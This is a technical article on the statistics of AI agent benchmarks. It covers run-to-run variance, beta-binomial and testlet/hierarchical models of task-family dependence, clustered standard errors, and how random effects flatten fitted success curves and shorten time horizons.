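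Miller's rule appears to overstate the benefit of repeated runs on programming problems. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Repetition could reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1/ρ, which had a median of 1.34 across models, compared with 3 under Miller's assumption. Even unlimited runs would narrow the median model's confidence interval by only 14%.

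An evaluator with a fixed number of runs should spread them over as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues show this by writing the variance for n unrelated tasks and a total of B runs as V(between)/n + V(run)/B. Dividing the runs differently doesn't change the second term, so only n matters. With 400 runs, and five times as much variance between tasks as between runs, 100 tasks with 4 runs each give a standard error 68% lower than 10 tasks with 40 runs each. Repeating runs makes sense once the evaluator has used every available task.

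This argument treats new tasks as free. Zhou and colleagues include their cost and find that the best number of runs per task is

√[V(run) × cost of a task / (V(between) × cost of a run)]

If the evaluator in the running example adds whole families of three tasks, V(between) is 3 × 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.25, because the three tasks in each family share its deviation. Eight runs per task are then optimal if creating a task costs as much as 160 runs. That is plausible for a task of several hours that engineers must write, test and time, so METR's eight runs aren't necessarily wasteful. The exact number of runs also matters little. On the LeetCode problems, making 5 runs instead of the optimal 16 or so widens the interval by only 1.3%.

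Running each task a second time also distinguishes an agent that has a 50% chance on every task from one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. With one run per task, the two agents produce the same kind of data. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half the problems were enough to estimate the intraclass correlation on the other half to within about 0.1 on average.

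Lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words, is a poor substitute for repeated runs. In Miller's example with true-or-false questions, a model at zero temperature always gives its more likely answer. This eliminates variance between runs but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is no lower than for a single run at normal temperature.

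### Spread across runs and uncertainty about new tasks

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) conducted the largest study of variation between agent runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified, each with two scaffolds (the software that gives a model its tools) and at two temperatures. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 issues, for 60,000 attempts in total. Depending on the combination, the share of issues solved had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points across the ten runs, and the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

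Setting the temperature to zero did not remove this variation, because the software that runs the models introduces small numerical differences. In one pair of runs at zero temperature, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens (words or parts of words). Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the issue.

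Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement at the usual 5% significance level requires about nine runs of each agent over the benchmark. A one-point improvement requires 36. These numbers apply to differences on the same 500 issues, so an agent could be reliably two points better on them and no better on 500 others.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty about other issues. For example, the model DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold solved 34.4% of issues on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. This implies a V(run) of 500 × 0.015², or 0.11, about half the total variance of 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.23. Averaging ten runs reduces the error from run-to-run variation from 1.5 points to 0.5, but it reduces the standard error for new issues of the same kind only from 2.1 points to 1.6. That standard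 error would be larger after allowing for issues that share a repository.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these two components prediction noise, from different answers to one question, and data noise, from the choice of questions. In Wang's example, two models answer 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Each model gives the same answers on every run, so its score doesn't vary between runs, but its score on new sets of 100 questions would vary with a standard deviation of about 5. Measuring prediction noise alone is enough only when the particular questions are what matters, as in a driving test whose questions are public.

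Many evaluations report only the spread between runs. *RecurSciBench* (2026), which tests agents on scientific research tasks, gives one agent a score of 0.505 with a standard error of 0.006, calculated entirely from repeated runs of each task. This is a reasonable estimate of how much the score would change if the same tasks were run again, but it understates the uncertainty about research tasks in general. In *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where agents make programs run faster, an agent's reward on one task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points between runs on average, while its overall score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9, because most of the variation cancels out when averaged over many tasks. An agent can therefore have a steady overall score even if its results on each task are erratic, and it could still score very differently on a new set of tasks.

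In an extreme case, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, with 52 runs for each of six pairings of agent and model. They scored each program by the chance that it ranks a late flight above an on-time one. The median standard deviation between runs of the same pairing was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairing averages. The 312 runs measure performance on this task well, but they count as a single observation about other tasks because F and M are both one.

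Pooling all the runs into one calculation overstates the uncertainty for the existing tasks, because it treats lasting differences between them as random variation, and understates the uncertainty for new tasks. On the LeetCode problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the pooled interval was about twice as wide as it should be for the same problems and half as wide as it should be for new ones.

Mustahsan and colleagues give the pooled standard error of an average μ̂ over n questions and T trials as √[μ̂(1 − μ̂)/(Tn)]. Later in the same paper, they advise working with the average for each question, since pooling individual trials would violate independence. Using question averages is the right approach for new questions, and the intervals in their results mostly match it. For example, GPT-4o averaged 6.6% correct on the 26 hardest questions in GAIA, a benchmark that requires reasoning and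 tool use. The reported 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 12.2%, whereas the pooled formula, with 1,664 trials, would give 5.4% to 7.8%.

They measured the intraclass correlation directly. GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, attempted all 165 GAIA questions 64 times each. Those two agents and six others also attempted 50 FRAMES questions, which require combining facts from several documents, 64 times each. Within GAIA's three difficulty levels, the correlation ranged from 0.304 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.774 for GPT-5 on the easiest. On FRAMES it ranged from 0.50 to 0.74.

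The correlation between runs rises when an agent's results on each question are more consistent, but also when questions differ more in difficulty for the agent. Mustahsan and colleagues interpret a high correlation as a sign of consistency, and conclude that GPT-5 (0.629) is much more consistent than GPT-4o (0.304) on the hardest GAIA questions. But their figures imply a variance between runs of about 0.09 for GPT-5 and 0.04 for GPT-4o, so GPT-5 was less predictable on a given question. Its correlation was higher because it could solve some questions and not others, while GPT-4o failed nearly all of them.

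Correlation estimates from few trials also need a correction. On the same questions, GPT-4o's estimated correlation was 0.43 with two trials and 0.30 with 64. The variance of observed success rates includes V(run)/T, which is large when T, the number of trials, is small. Zhou and colleagues subtract this term before calculating the correlation.

Shares of variance are comparable between studies only if the clusters are of the same kind. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) attribute about 54% of the variance in their agents' scores to repetition of the same configuration. The remaining 46% lies between configurations, which differ in, for example, their instructions and the time allowed. The 46% is therefore not a correlation between runs of one task in the sense used here.

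### The beta-binomial model

A binomial model of T runs gives every task of the same length the same chance of success. The beta-binomial model gives each task its own chance, drawn from a beta distribution, which is a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. If p̄ is the average chance at that length, the task's own chance has a variance of

p̄(1 − p̄)ρ

The extra-variance parameter ρ is the intraclass correlation of runs. The model reduces to the binomial when ρ is 0, and the agent either always succeeds or always fails at each task when ρ is 1. When p̄ is 1/2, a ρ of 1/3 spreads the tasks' success probabilities evenly between 0 and 1, as in Miller's example. A lower ρ concentrates them around 1/2, and a higher one pushes them towards 0 and 1.

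The variance of the number of successes in T runs is T p̄(1 − p̄)[1 + (T − 1)ρ]. The bracket is the design effect, so T runs are worth

T/(1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As T grows, this approaches 1/ρ. With a ρ of 0.67, even a thousand runs of one task are worth only about 1.5.

The beta-binomial model fits agent data reasonably well with a suitable ρ. Bjarnason and colleagues report that DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym scaffold, which averages 34.4%, would solve 15.5% of issues in all five runs and 52.9% in at least one. A binomial model with the same chance of success on every issue predicts 0.5% and 88%, while a beta-binomial with a ρ of 0.6 predicts 17% and 54%.

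Using a binomial model when runs are correlated can make intervals far too narrow. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) compares the binomial with the beta-binomial, which allows for correlation, on language models' repeated judgements of whether answers are correct. On the VerifyBench dataset, the binomial intervals were about a twelfth as wide as the beta-binomial ones. They contained the true rate of wrongly accepted answers in none of the 21 settings, while the beta-binomial intervals contained it in 19. On a harder version of the dataset, even the beta-binomial intervals contained the true rate in only 12 of 21 settings.

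In its March 2026 research note, METR fitted a beta-binomial regression as one of several alternatives to its standard success curve. In this model, the average chance of success, p, follows the logistic curve multiplied by 0.995, so that success is never certain. Each task's chance varies around that average with a variance of p(1 − p) × 0.1. METR set the 0.1 by hand instead of estimating it from the data. Under this assumption, eight runs of the same task give as much information about the average chance of success as 8/(1 + 7 × 0.1), or about 4.7, independent runs.

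The value of ρ affects how much an unexpected result changes the fit. Suppose the curve gives an agent a 99% chance of success on a task and the agent fails all eight runs. The probability of this is 1 in 10^16 under a binomial model, about one in a million with a ρ of 0.1, and about one in 300 with a ρ of 0.67. A binomial fit shifts the curve a long way to make such a result less improbable, and a higher ρ reduces that shift. METR's standard fit uses success rates, which divides each task's log-likelihood by its number of runs. If every task has eight runs, the best-fitting curve is the same as the binomial fit's.

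METR's own results suggest that a ρ of 0.1 is too low, at least for long tasks. With a ρ of 0.1 and an average success rate of 50%, six runs of a task would all have the same outcome on about 9% of tasks. GPT-5's runs all had the same outcome on about two-thirds of tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours long, which requires a ρ of about 0.7. Differences in length explain little of this, since all the tasks in that range are close to GPT-5's horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's success rates on the five eight-hour RE-Bench problems were 0%, 25%, 25%, 50% and 100%. These imply a ρ of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, although five tasks are too few to estimate it precisely.

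Recent results from other benchmarks also give a ρ well above 0.1. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted each of 50 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer use, five times. It succeeded every time on 42 tasks, four times out of five on two, and never on six, which gives a ρ of 0.93.

| Source | Agent and tasks | ρ | Eight runs are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, assumed | All agents and tasks | 0.10 | 4.7 |
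| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-4o, hardest GAIA questions | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5, FRAMES | 0.50 | 1.8 |
| METR, from results | GPT-5, tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours | about 0.67 | 1.4 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Median model, LeetCode problems | 0.74 | 1.3 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues | GPT-5, easiest GAIA questions | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| *cua-speedrun* | GPT-6 Astra, OSWorld | 0.93 | 1.1 |

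Most of these correlations are partly due to differences in difficulty that task length would help explain, whereas METR's ρ covers only the correlation that remains after accounting for length. It is therefore fairer to compare METR's ρ with values for tasks of similar difficulty, such as GPT-5's on METR's suite and those within each GAIA level. Even the lowest of these is three times the value METR assumes.

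Some agents vary more between runs than others. In *AgentLens* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, the model GLM-5.1 had mixed results over five runs on 16 of 32 test scenarios. The benchmark's developers had chosen it as a mid-range model that would be erratic. In one setting of *Bank-World*, a Gemini model had mixed results on 19 of 25 tasks. A single ρ for every agent and every task length is therefore hard to justify. With about eight runs per task, METR could estimate a separate ρ for each agent along with its horizon and slope. METR did say that it included the alternative fits to show how much results could vary, and that it hadn't spent much time on any one of them.

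Even with a better value of ρ, the beta-binomial would not account for dependence between related tasks, because it draws each task's chance of success independently. In this model, two crosswords from one family are as unrelated as a crossword and a trading program.

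## Testlet and hierarchical models of the dependence

### Testlets in examinations

A model can link two crossword tasks from one family only if it includes a term that both tasks share. Psychometricians developed such terms for testlets, sets of exam questions that share a reading passage or other stimulus. Howard Wainer and G. L. Kiely introduced the word in 1987 in an essay on computerised adaptive tests, in which a computer chooses each question based on the pupil's earlier answers. In such a test, one question can give away the answer to the next, and nobody checks the combination each pupil sees. Wainer and Kiely proposed that the computer choose among small bundles of questions that experts had already checked together.

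Answers within a bundle of questions are correlated. One early remedy was to score the bundle as a single question worth several marks, so a pupil who answered three of five questions correctly scored 3. This makes the dependence harmless, but it discards which three questions the pupil got right.

Bradlow, Wainer and Wang (1998), in *A Bayesian Random Effects Model for Testlets*, kept the individual questions and added a random effect, a term that the model treats as a draw from a distribution whose variance it estimates. Their model, which reached a journal in 1999, is

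P(correct) = Φ(a(θ − b − γ)), with γ drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has almost the same shape as the logistic. As usual, θ is ability, b is difficulty and a is steepness. Each pupil has a separate γ for each testlet, shared by all the testlet's questions. A pupil who knows a lot about volcanoes has a negative γ on a passage about volcanoes, because the model subtracts γ along with the difficulty. If σ² is zero, the model reduces to ordinary item response theory. Otherwise, answers are independent given both θ and γ, but not given θ alone.

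Wen-Chung Wang and Mark Wilson published a simpler version in 2005, the Rasch testlet model:

logit P = θ − b + γ

All questions now have the same steepness, as in the Rasch model, the simplest model in item response theory. Each testlet has its own variance, so an examiner can see which passages cause the most dependence.

Both are special cases of the bifactor model, in which every question depends on a general ability and on one specific ability, s, that it shares with the other questions in its group:

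logit P = a₀θ + a₁s − c

Here c is a constant for the question, and a₀ and a₁ measure how strongly the question depends on each ability. In a testlet model, the ratio of a₁ to a₀ is the same for every question in a testlet. The bifactor model lets this ratio vary between questions, which helps if pupils can answer one of them without reading the passage. But estimating a separate a₁ for each question takes many respondents. An examination board has thousands, while METR has tested a few dozen agents, so the Rasch testlet model is the more realistic starting point for agent data.

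### The cost of ignoring testlets

In 2000, Wainer and Xiaohui Wang fitted models with and without testlet effects to 50 reading passages and 36 listening exercises from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, treating each passage or exercise as a testlet. Both models estimated difficulty accurately, but the one without testlet effects gave biased estimates of steepness and substantially overstated how much information the test gave about ability. In simulations, Bradlow and colleagues found that the error in precision depended on how much the testlet effects varied and on the testlet design.

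A rough calculation with the Rasch testlet model shows how much testlet effects add to the error in measuring ability. Suppose an exam has four passages with ten questions each, and the testlet effects γ have a variance of 0.5, half the variance of ability θ. Each question provides about 0.2 units of information about θ + γ, the pupil's level on that passage. Ten questions provide 2 units, so they measure that level with an error variance of 1/2. As a measure of θ alone, the passage has an error variance of 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, because γ adds its own variance. Averaging four passages gives a variance of 0.25 and a standard error of 0.5.

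A model without γ underestimates the steepness by about 8%, because the testlet effects blur the relation between ability and success. It also treats the 40 questions as independent, which gives a total of about 6.8 units of information and a standard error of 0.38, nearly a quarter too small.

The bias can also overstate steepness. If one long passage supplies most of the questions, the fitted ability partly reflects skill at that passage, so the passage's questions appear to distinguish unusually well between strong and weak pupils.

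### Two kinds of family effect

For agents, the testlet effect is γ(agent, family), where the agent replaces the pupil and the task family replaces the passage. It can be converted directly into human time. At a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length, a γ of +0.6 doubles the agent's horizon within that family, so an agent with a two-hour horizon overall would have a four-hour horizon on a family such as crosswords.

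Testlet models have no term for δ(family), the family effect that all agents share, because the estimated question difficulties absorb it. METR fixes task difficulties instead of estimating them, so δ(family) stays in the residual.

*BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from agents' results and compared it with human time. On METR's suites, the estimated difficulty and the logarithm of human time each accounted for 81% of the variance in the other (R² = 0.81). The other 19% consists of δ, u and estimation error. This share is small only because the tasks range from seconds to many hours. Among tasks of the same length, human time explains none of the differences in difficulty, and δ and u remain in full.

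A horizon model therefore needs both family terms. A model with only γ treats a family that is hard for every agent as a separate coincidence for each agent, so it overstates how precisely 26 agents' results determine the average curve. A model with only δ treats an agent's particular strength in a family as separate good luck on each task, so it overstates how precisely that agent's results determine its horizon.

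### What the data can identify

The following made-up residuals, in log-odds, are averages over each family's tasks. A negative number means the agent did worse than its horizon and the task lengths predict.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family 1 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Family 2 | +0.9 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.0 |

Agent A's results alone show only that it did badly on one family and well on the other. Results from all three agents show that they share most of the first family's residual, so δ is about −1.0 and agent A's γ is about −0.3. In the second family, δ is about zero, so agent A's residual of +0.9 is all γ.

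A model does the same across all families at once. Two agents' residuals share δ but not γ, so their covariance across families estimates the variance of δ. That covariance also includes some of the variance of u, because a badly written task affects every agent and its effect doesn't fully average out in a small family.

This works only if different agents' γ terms are independent, and related agents violate that assumption. Of the 20 agents for which METR plotted curves in its March 2026 note, 11 came from OpenAI and 8 from Anthropic. If a developer trains several models on cybersecurity, they share an advantage there, and part of that advantage ends up in the estimate of δ. A term for each combination of developer and family could separate this advantage from δ, but there would be few developers from which to estimate it.

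When a family has only one task, δ and u appear only as a sum, and so do γ and v, so data from more agents can't separate the two terms in either sum. The model can divide each sum only by using variances estimated from larger families, which assumes that single-task families vary in the same way.

Nguyen and Fithian's model needs more data because it lets the family variance and the task variance each change smoothly with human time. The sum of the two variances is easier to estimate than the split between them, because the split at each length has to be estimated from the few families that have several tasks of that length.

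Errors in human times also complicate the task variance. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) fitted a Bayesian model in which difficulty depends on log human time plus a random term for each task, with one variance for all tasks. A statistician who works with METR commented that this variance includes the errors in estimated task times, which are larger than those in measured times. The statistician's own model handled tasks with estimated times separately from those with measured times. Moss acknowledged that treating the times as exactly known makes the published intervals too narrow.

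The number of families limits how well any model can estimate a family variance, however many tasks and runs each family has. Even if an analyst knew every family's effect exactly and the estimated standard deviation was 1, the 95% interval for the true value would run from 0.86 to 1.19 with 79 families, from 0.71 to 1.70 with 12, and from 0.60 to 2.87 with 5. In practice, analysts estimate family effects with error, so the intervals are wider. With five families, the variance estimate depends heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions.

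### Fitting a Bayesian version

A Bayesian analysis expresses those assumptions as prior distributions and updates them with the data. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) describes a software package that the UK AI Security Institute has released for such analyses of AI evaluations. The paper's workflow would apply to the five-term equation for log-odds as follows.

1. Write down how the data arise. The number of successes in an agent's runs at a task is binomial, with log-odds equal to β(log h − log t) + δ + u + γ + v. Each of the last four terms has a normal distribution with mean zero and its own standard deviation.
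2. Choose priors for the horizons, the slope and the four standard deviations. Simulate data from these priors before looking at the real results. If simulated agents often solve ten-hour tasks and fail ten-second ones, the priors are too wide.
3. Write each random effect as its standard deviation times a standard normal variable, for example δ = σz. Statisticians call this a non-centred parameterisation. It doesn't change the model, but it helps the software when a standard deviation may be close to zero.
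4. Draw samples from the posterior, the distribution of parameter values given the data, by Markov chain Monte Carlo. This method moves through possible values and visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability. By default, Luettgau and colleagues run four separate chains, discard 2,000 draws from each as a warm-up and keep 2,000 to 4,000.
5. Check the sampling. The chains should agree with one another, which a statistic called R-hat measures (it should be close to 1.00), and there should be almost no divergences, points where the numerical method broke down.
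6. Check the model by simulating new data from it. Nguyen and Fithian did a similar check on the shared-slope regression with independent runs. That model predicted that about 60% of agent–task pairs would have the same outcome on every run, but 83% did, so it needed a term for correlation among runs.
7. Calculate each agent's horizon from every draw, after averaging the success curve over easy and hard tasks. The middle 95% of these values is an interval for the horizon, and it includes the uncertainty about the variances.

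With 26 agents, 228 tasks and 79 families, there are 79 values of δ, 228 of u, 2,054 of γ and 5,928 of v. Together these outnumber the 5,928 success rates that the agents would produce if each attempted every task. The fit is still possible because the four standard deviations estimated with them limit how far the individual terms can move from zero.

The limit produces partial pooling, a compromise between treating each family separately and treating all families as alike. When the variances are known and the effects are roughly normal, the estimate of a family's effect is its observed deviation multiplied by

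V(family) / [V(family) + V(task)/M + V(run)/(MT)]

where M is the number of tasks in the family and T is the number of runs per task. In the running example, V(family) is 0.05, V(task) and V(run) are 0.10, and T is 8. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of a family's runs when the curve predicts 50%.

| Tasks in the family | Observed deviation (points) | Multiplier | Estimated family effect (points) |
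|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | 0.31 | +9 |
| 3 | +30 | 0.57 | +17 |
| 20 | +30 | 0.90 | +27 |

The estimate for the single-task family shrinks most, because that one task may simply be easy. Even with unlimited runs, the multiplier for the three-task family would rise only from 0.57 to 0.60.

The prior matters because it influences V(family). Luettgau and colleagues give the standard deviation between domains a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which puts 95% of the probability below 0.2. A standard deviation of 0.1 corresponds to about 2.5 percentage points near a 50% success rate. If family effects had that standard deviation, the multiplier for the three-task family would be 0.016, and the observed 30 points would shrink to half a point. Their benchmarks have hundreds or thousands of questions per domain, so the data can outweigh this prior. The prior is far too narrow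 for agent tasks in families of two or three, because recording one task at four times its true length is enough to shift the log-odds by 1.2.

Nguyen and Fithian fit their model by maximum likelihood, without priors on the variances. They use the EM algorithm, which alternates between estimating the distribution of each task's difficulty given the current curve and variances, and updating the curve and variances given those distributions. This gives a single estimate of each variance, so intervals calculated from these estimates would omit the uncertainty about the variances.

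Adding γ to their model would complicate this calculation. Without γ, tasks in a family are independent once the family effect is fixed, so we can average over one task's difficulty at a time. Adding γ links each agent's results across the family's tasks, while each task's results are also linked across agents, so the averages no longer separate, although Markov chain Monte Carlo does not require this separation.

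### Hierarchical models of AI evaluations

Luettgau and colleagues demonstrate HiBayES on three problems. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding questions and 84% of 6,768 reasoning questions. Pooling all the answers gives an overall accuracy of about 78%, close to the reasoning score because there were far more reasoning questions. The hierarchical model puts overall performance midway between the two domains. Its interval is wide enough to span both, which is reasonable because two domains are weak evidence about ability in general.

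They also argue that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly small compared with the model's intervals for each domain. But this compares one standard error with a 95% interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. For the reasoning score, an ordinary 95% interval runs from 83% to 85%, the same as the model's, and for coding the two intervals are nearly the same. Partial pooling changes almost nothing within a domain of thousands of questions. It helps when groups are small, or when the aim is to generalise beyond the groups tested.

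The second problem compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on two coding and two reasoning benchmarks. The hierarchical model nests benchmarks within domains and domains within each language model, so each language model has its own effect for every domain and benchmark. These effects resemble γ, but the hierarchical model has no shared difficulty term. A benchmark that is hard for both language models therefore lowers two separate effects, and the estimated variance mixes δ with γ. Results from two language models could begin to separate them.

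The third is closest to METR's case. Four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA about ten times each, for 11,650 attempts. The statistical model includes a shared effect for each task and a beta-binomial term for correlation among runs, but no family effects. It predicted the data better than a binomial version because most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1.

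*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, a follow-up presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, extends these comparisons. It tested simple confidence intervals, bootstraps of individual questions and of whole clusters, and hierarchical Bayesian models. On the agentic benchmark, the hierarchical models' estimates of the effect of reasoning effort were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than the cluster bootstrap's. Some of that stability is automatic, because a prior limits how much estimates move when data are scarce. The stable estimates are accurate only if the prior is reasonable.

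*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the same three-level structure as METR, with repeated samples nested in instances and instances nested in scenarios. It averages pass rates upward through the levels and propagates the uncertainty. It also cites a benchmark in which no language model, including those that led the overall ranking, was consistently best across all scenarios. The γ term would produce this pattern, but chance can also reorder agents of similar ability.

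The table compares the terms in these models with those in the decomposition.

| Model | δ (family) | u (task) | γ (agent, family) | v (agent, task) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradlow and colleagues, exams | part of b | part of b | yes | no |
| METR, standard fit | no | no | no | no |
| Moss | no | yes | no | no |
| Luettgau and colleagues, four benchmarks | no | no | yes, mixed with δ | no |
| Luettgau and colleagues, GAIA | no | yes | no | yes |
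| Nguyen and Fithian, second model | yes | yes | no | yes |

The family effect in Nguyen and Fithian's model replaces METR's family weights. The missing γ matters less for their horizons, which they report as point estimates, than it would for intervals calculated from the same model.

### Correcting for clusters without modelling them

Generalized estimating equations avoid most of these choices. Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced them in 1986 for medical studies that measure each patient repeatedly. The analyst specifies only the average success curve and a working guess about the correlation within clusters. If the guess is wrong, the estimated curve is less precise but still correct on average in large samples, provided the specified curve has the right shape. The standard errors come from the observed residuals instead of the guess.

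With independence as the working guess, the method gives exactly METR's fitted curve. For each family f, the analyst then calculates

s(f) = Σ w(S − p)x

where the sum covers the family's tasks, S − p is the gap between the observed and predicted success rate, w is the task's weight, and x is the pair (1, log t). The variance of the fitted coefficients is

A⁻¹ [Σ s(f)s(f)ᵀ] A⁻¹

where A = Σ w p(1 − p)xxᵀ, summed over all tasks, measures how strongly the data constrain the curve. This is the regression counterpart of the clustered standard error that Miller recommends for average scores.

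The correction adds up the residuals within a family before squaring them. If three tasks have equal weights and residuals of +0.3, +0.2 and +0.1, the squared sum is 0.36. Squaring each residual separately, as if the tasks were independent, and then adding would give only 0.14. Residuals of +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 would cancel, and the family would contribute nothing to the uncertainty about the curve's height.

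The method puts all of an agent's runs on a family in one cluster, so it accounts for δ, γ, u, v and run-to-run variation together without estimating any of them. That is enough to estimate the uncertainty of a single agent's horizon. Unlike a model with random effects, though, it can't distinguish an unusual agent from an unusual family, or use an agent's success on one crossword to predict its success on another.

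Like the clustered standard error, the method needs many clusters, and statisticians commonly advise at least 40. METR's suite has enough families overall, but for the strongest agents, only families with long tasks have much influence on the estimate, and there are far fewer of those. Small-sample corrections exist, but they can't supply information about families missing from the suite.

In its report AI 800-3, NIST, the US standards agency, used real and simulated benchmark data to compare generalised linear mixed models, the class that includes the random-effects models above, with methods that estimate accuracy without a regression. When the mixed models were well specified, they gave similar accuracy estimates and used the data more efficiently to estimate uncertainty. They also rest on more assumptions, though an analyst can check some of them. A horizon model without γ may not be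 well specified, so a cluster-based standard error is a useful check. If the mixed model's interval is much narrower than the cluster-based one, the model has probably left out some of the dependence.

### Predicting families that the model has not seen

Another way to compare models is to see how well they predict results on task families left out of the fit. METR did this in its March 2026 note with leave-one-family-out cross-validation. For each agent and family, it removed all of the agent's runs on that family, refitted the model, and predicted the agent's success rate on each task in that family. It scored the predictions by squared error and by log-likelihood, and combined the scores across families with weights proportional to the square root of family size. With 20 agents and about 80 families, this takes about 1,600 refits per method.

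The best method on both scores was a logistic regression in which all agents have the same slope. METR arrived at it through partial pooling. The old penalty in its code pulled every slope towards zero without good reason, so METR tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead. Predictions kept improving as the pull became stronger, and in the limit all the slopes are equal.

This means that the differences between the agents' true slopes are small compared with the errors in estimating each slope separately. It doesn't prove that the slopes are identical. The multiplier in the shrinkage formula is then close to zero, and ignoring the differences does less harm than estimating them badly. The choice between shared and separate slopes has a large effect for the strongest agents. METR's figures imply that a shared slope reduces the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours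 to about 8 hours 20 minutes.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 agents. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. The shared slope beat separate slopes on 11 of the 12 combinations of four scores and three task weightings. Both of their own models beat the shared slope on all the combinations they reported. Most of the improvement was for agents with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, where the relation between human time and difficulty is nearly flat. For most individual agents, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

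That improvement is not evidence for family effects, because Nguyen and Fithian's first model, which has a flexible difficulty curve but no random effects, also beats the shared slope throughout. The scores used for these comparisons depend only on each agent's predicted chance of success at a given length, so two models with the same success curves get the same scores even if one treats all tasks as independent and the other has strongly correlated families. To test the dependence, an analyst would have to score the joint probability of all the results in a held-out family. Nguyen and Fithian define such a score, the full log-likelihood, but leave it out of their 12 combinations.

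The two ways of holding out data also test different things once a model contains δ. METR removes one agent's runs on a family and keeps the other agents' runs. Those remaining runs don't affect the held-out predictions of METR's standard fit, which is done separately for each agent, but a model with a shared family effect could use them to estimate the family's difficulty and so predict the missing agent's results better. This is the relevant test for predicting how a new agent will do on the existing suite. For new kinds of task, the relevant test is Nguyen and Fithian's, which removes the family for every agent, so the model has to treat the family's δ as unknown.

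## How clustering changes the fitted curve and the horizons read from it

Clustering can change a fitted success curve as well as its error bars. Analysts often correct for it only by widening the interval around an unchanged estimate. This works in ordinary linear regression, because task effects that average to zero leave the line where it was. But logistic models with and without random effects estimate different quantities, as Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) explain in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*. Effects that average to zero in log-odds don't average to zero in probability, because a probability can't go above 100% or below 0%.

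Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 4 hours on tasks of typical difficulty, and a slope of 1 per natural-log unit of task length (about 0.7 per doubling, a little steeper than METR's average). The four residual terms from the decomposition, δ + u + γ + v, add up to a normally distributed effect with a standard deviation, σ, of 1.5 in log-odds. The agent's chances of success are then:

| Task length | Task one σ harder than typical | Typical task | Task one σ easier than typical | Average over all tasks |
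|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 78% | 94% | 99% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 47% | 80% | 95% | 73% |
| 4 hours | 18% | 50% | 82% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 5% | 20% | 53% | 27% |
| 64 hours | 1% | 6% | 22% | 11% |

The "typical task" column is the conditional curve, which sets the random effects to zero. The last column is the marginal curve, which averages over easy and hard tasks of the same length and is flatter. At one hour, a harder task lowers the agent's chance of success by 33 percentage points and an easier one raises it by only 15, so the average falls below the typical value. At 16 hours, the increase is larger than the decrease, so the average rises above the typical value.

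The amount of flattening depends on the total variance σ², not on how it is split between families and tasks. If every task were its own family, the error bars would shrink but the marginal curve would stay the same.

### The attenuation formula

Scott Zeger, Kung-Yee Liang and Paul Albert published an approximation for the flattening in 1988. The log-odds of success on a typical task are x = β(log h − log t), and r is the sum of the random effects.

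1. The logistic curve is close to a cumulative normal curve on a stretched scale: the probability at log-odds x + r is about Φ(c(x + r)), where c = 16√3/(15π), or 0.588.
2. Φ(c(x + r)) is the probability that a standard normal draw z is less than c(x + r), which is the same as the probability that z − cr is less than cx.
3. Averaging over tasks makes r random too. The quantity z − cr is then normal with a variance of 1 + c²σ², so the average probability is Φ(cx/√(1 + c²σ²)).
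4. Converting back to the logistic curve gives log-odds of x/√(1 + c²σ²).

Since c² is 0.346,

marginal slope ≈ conditional slope / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Some papers, including *Correcting for a Baseline Difference in Group Comparisons on a Binary Outcome*, write 0.346σ² as σ²/2.89 because c is about 1/1.7.

In the example, the square root is 1.33 and the marginal slope is 0.75. The 50% horizon stays at 4 hours, where x is zero. The 80% horizon on a typical task is 4 hours × 1/4, or 60 minutes. For a randomly drawn task it is 4 hours × (1/4)^1.33, or about 38 minutes. (Numerical integration without the approximation gives 35.)

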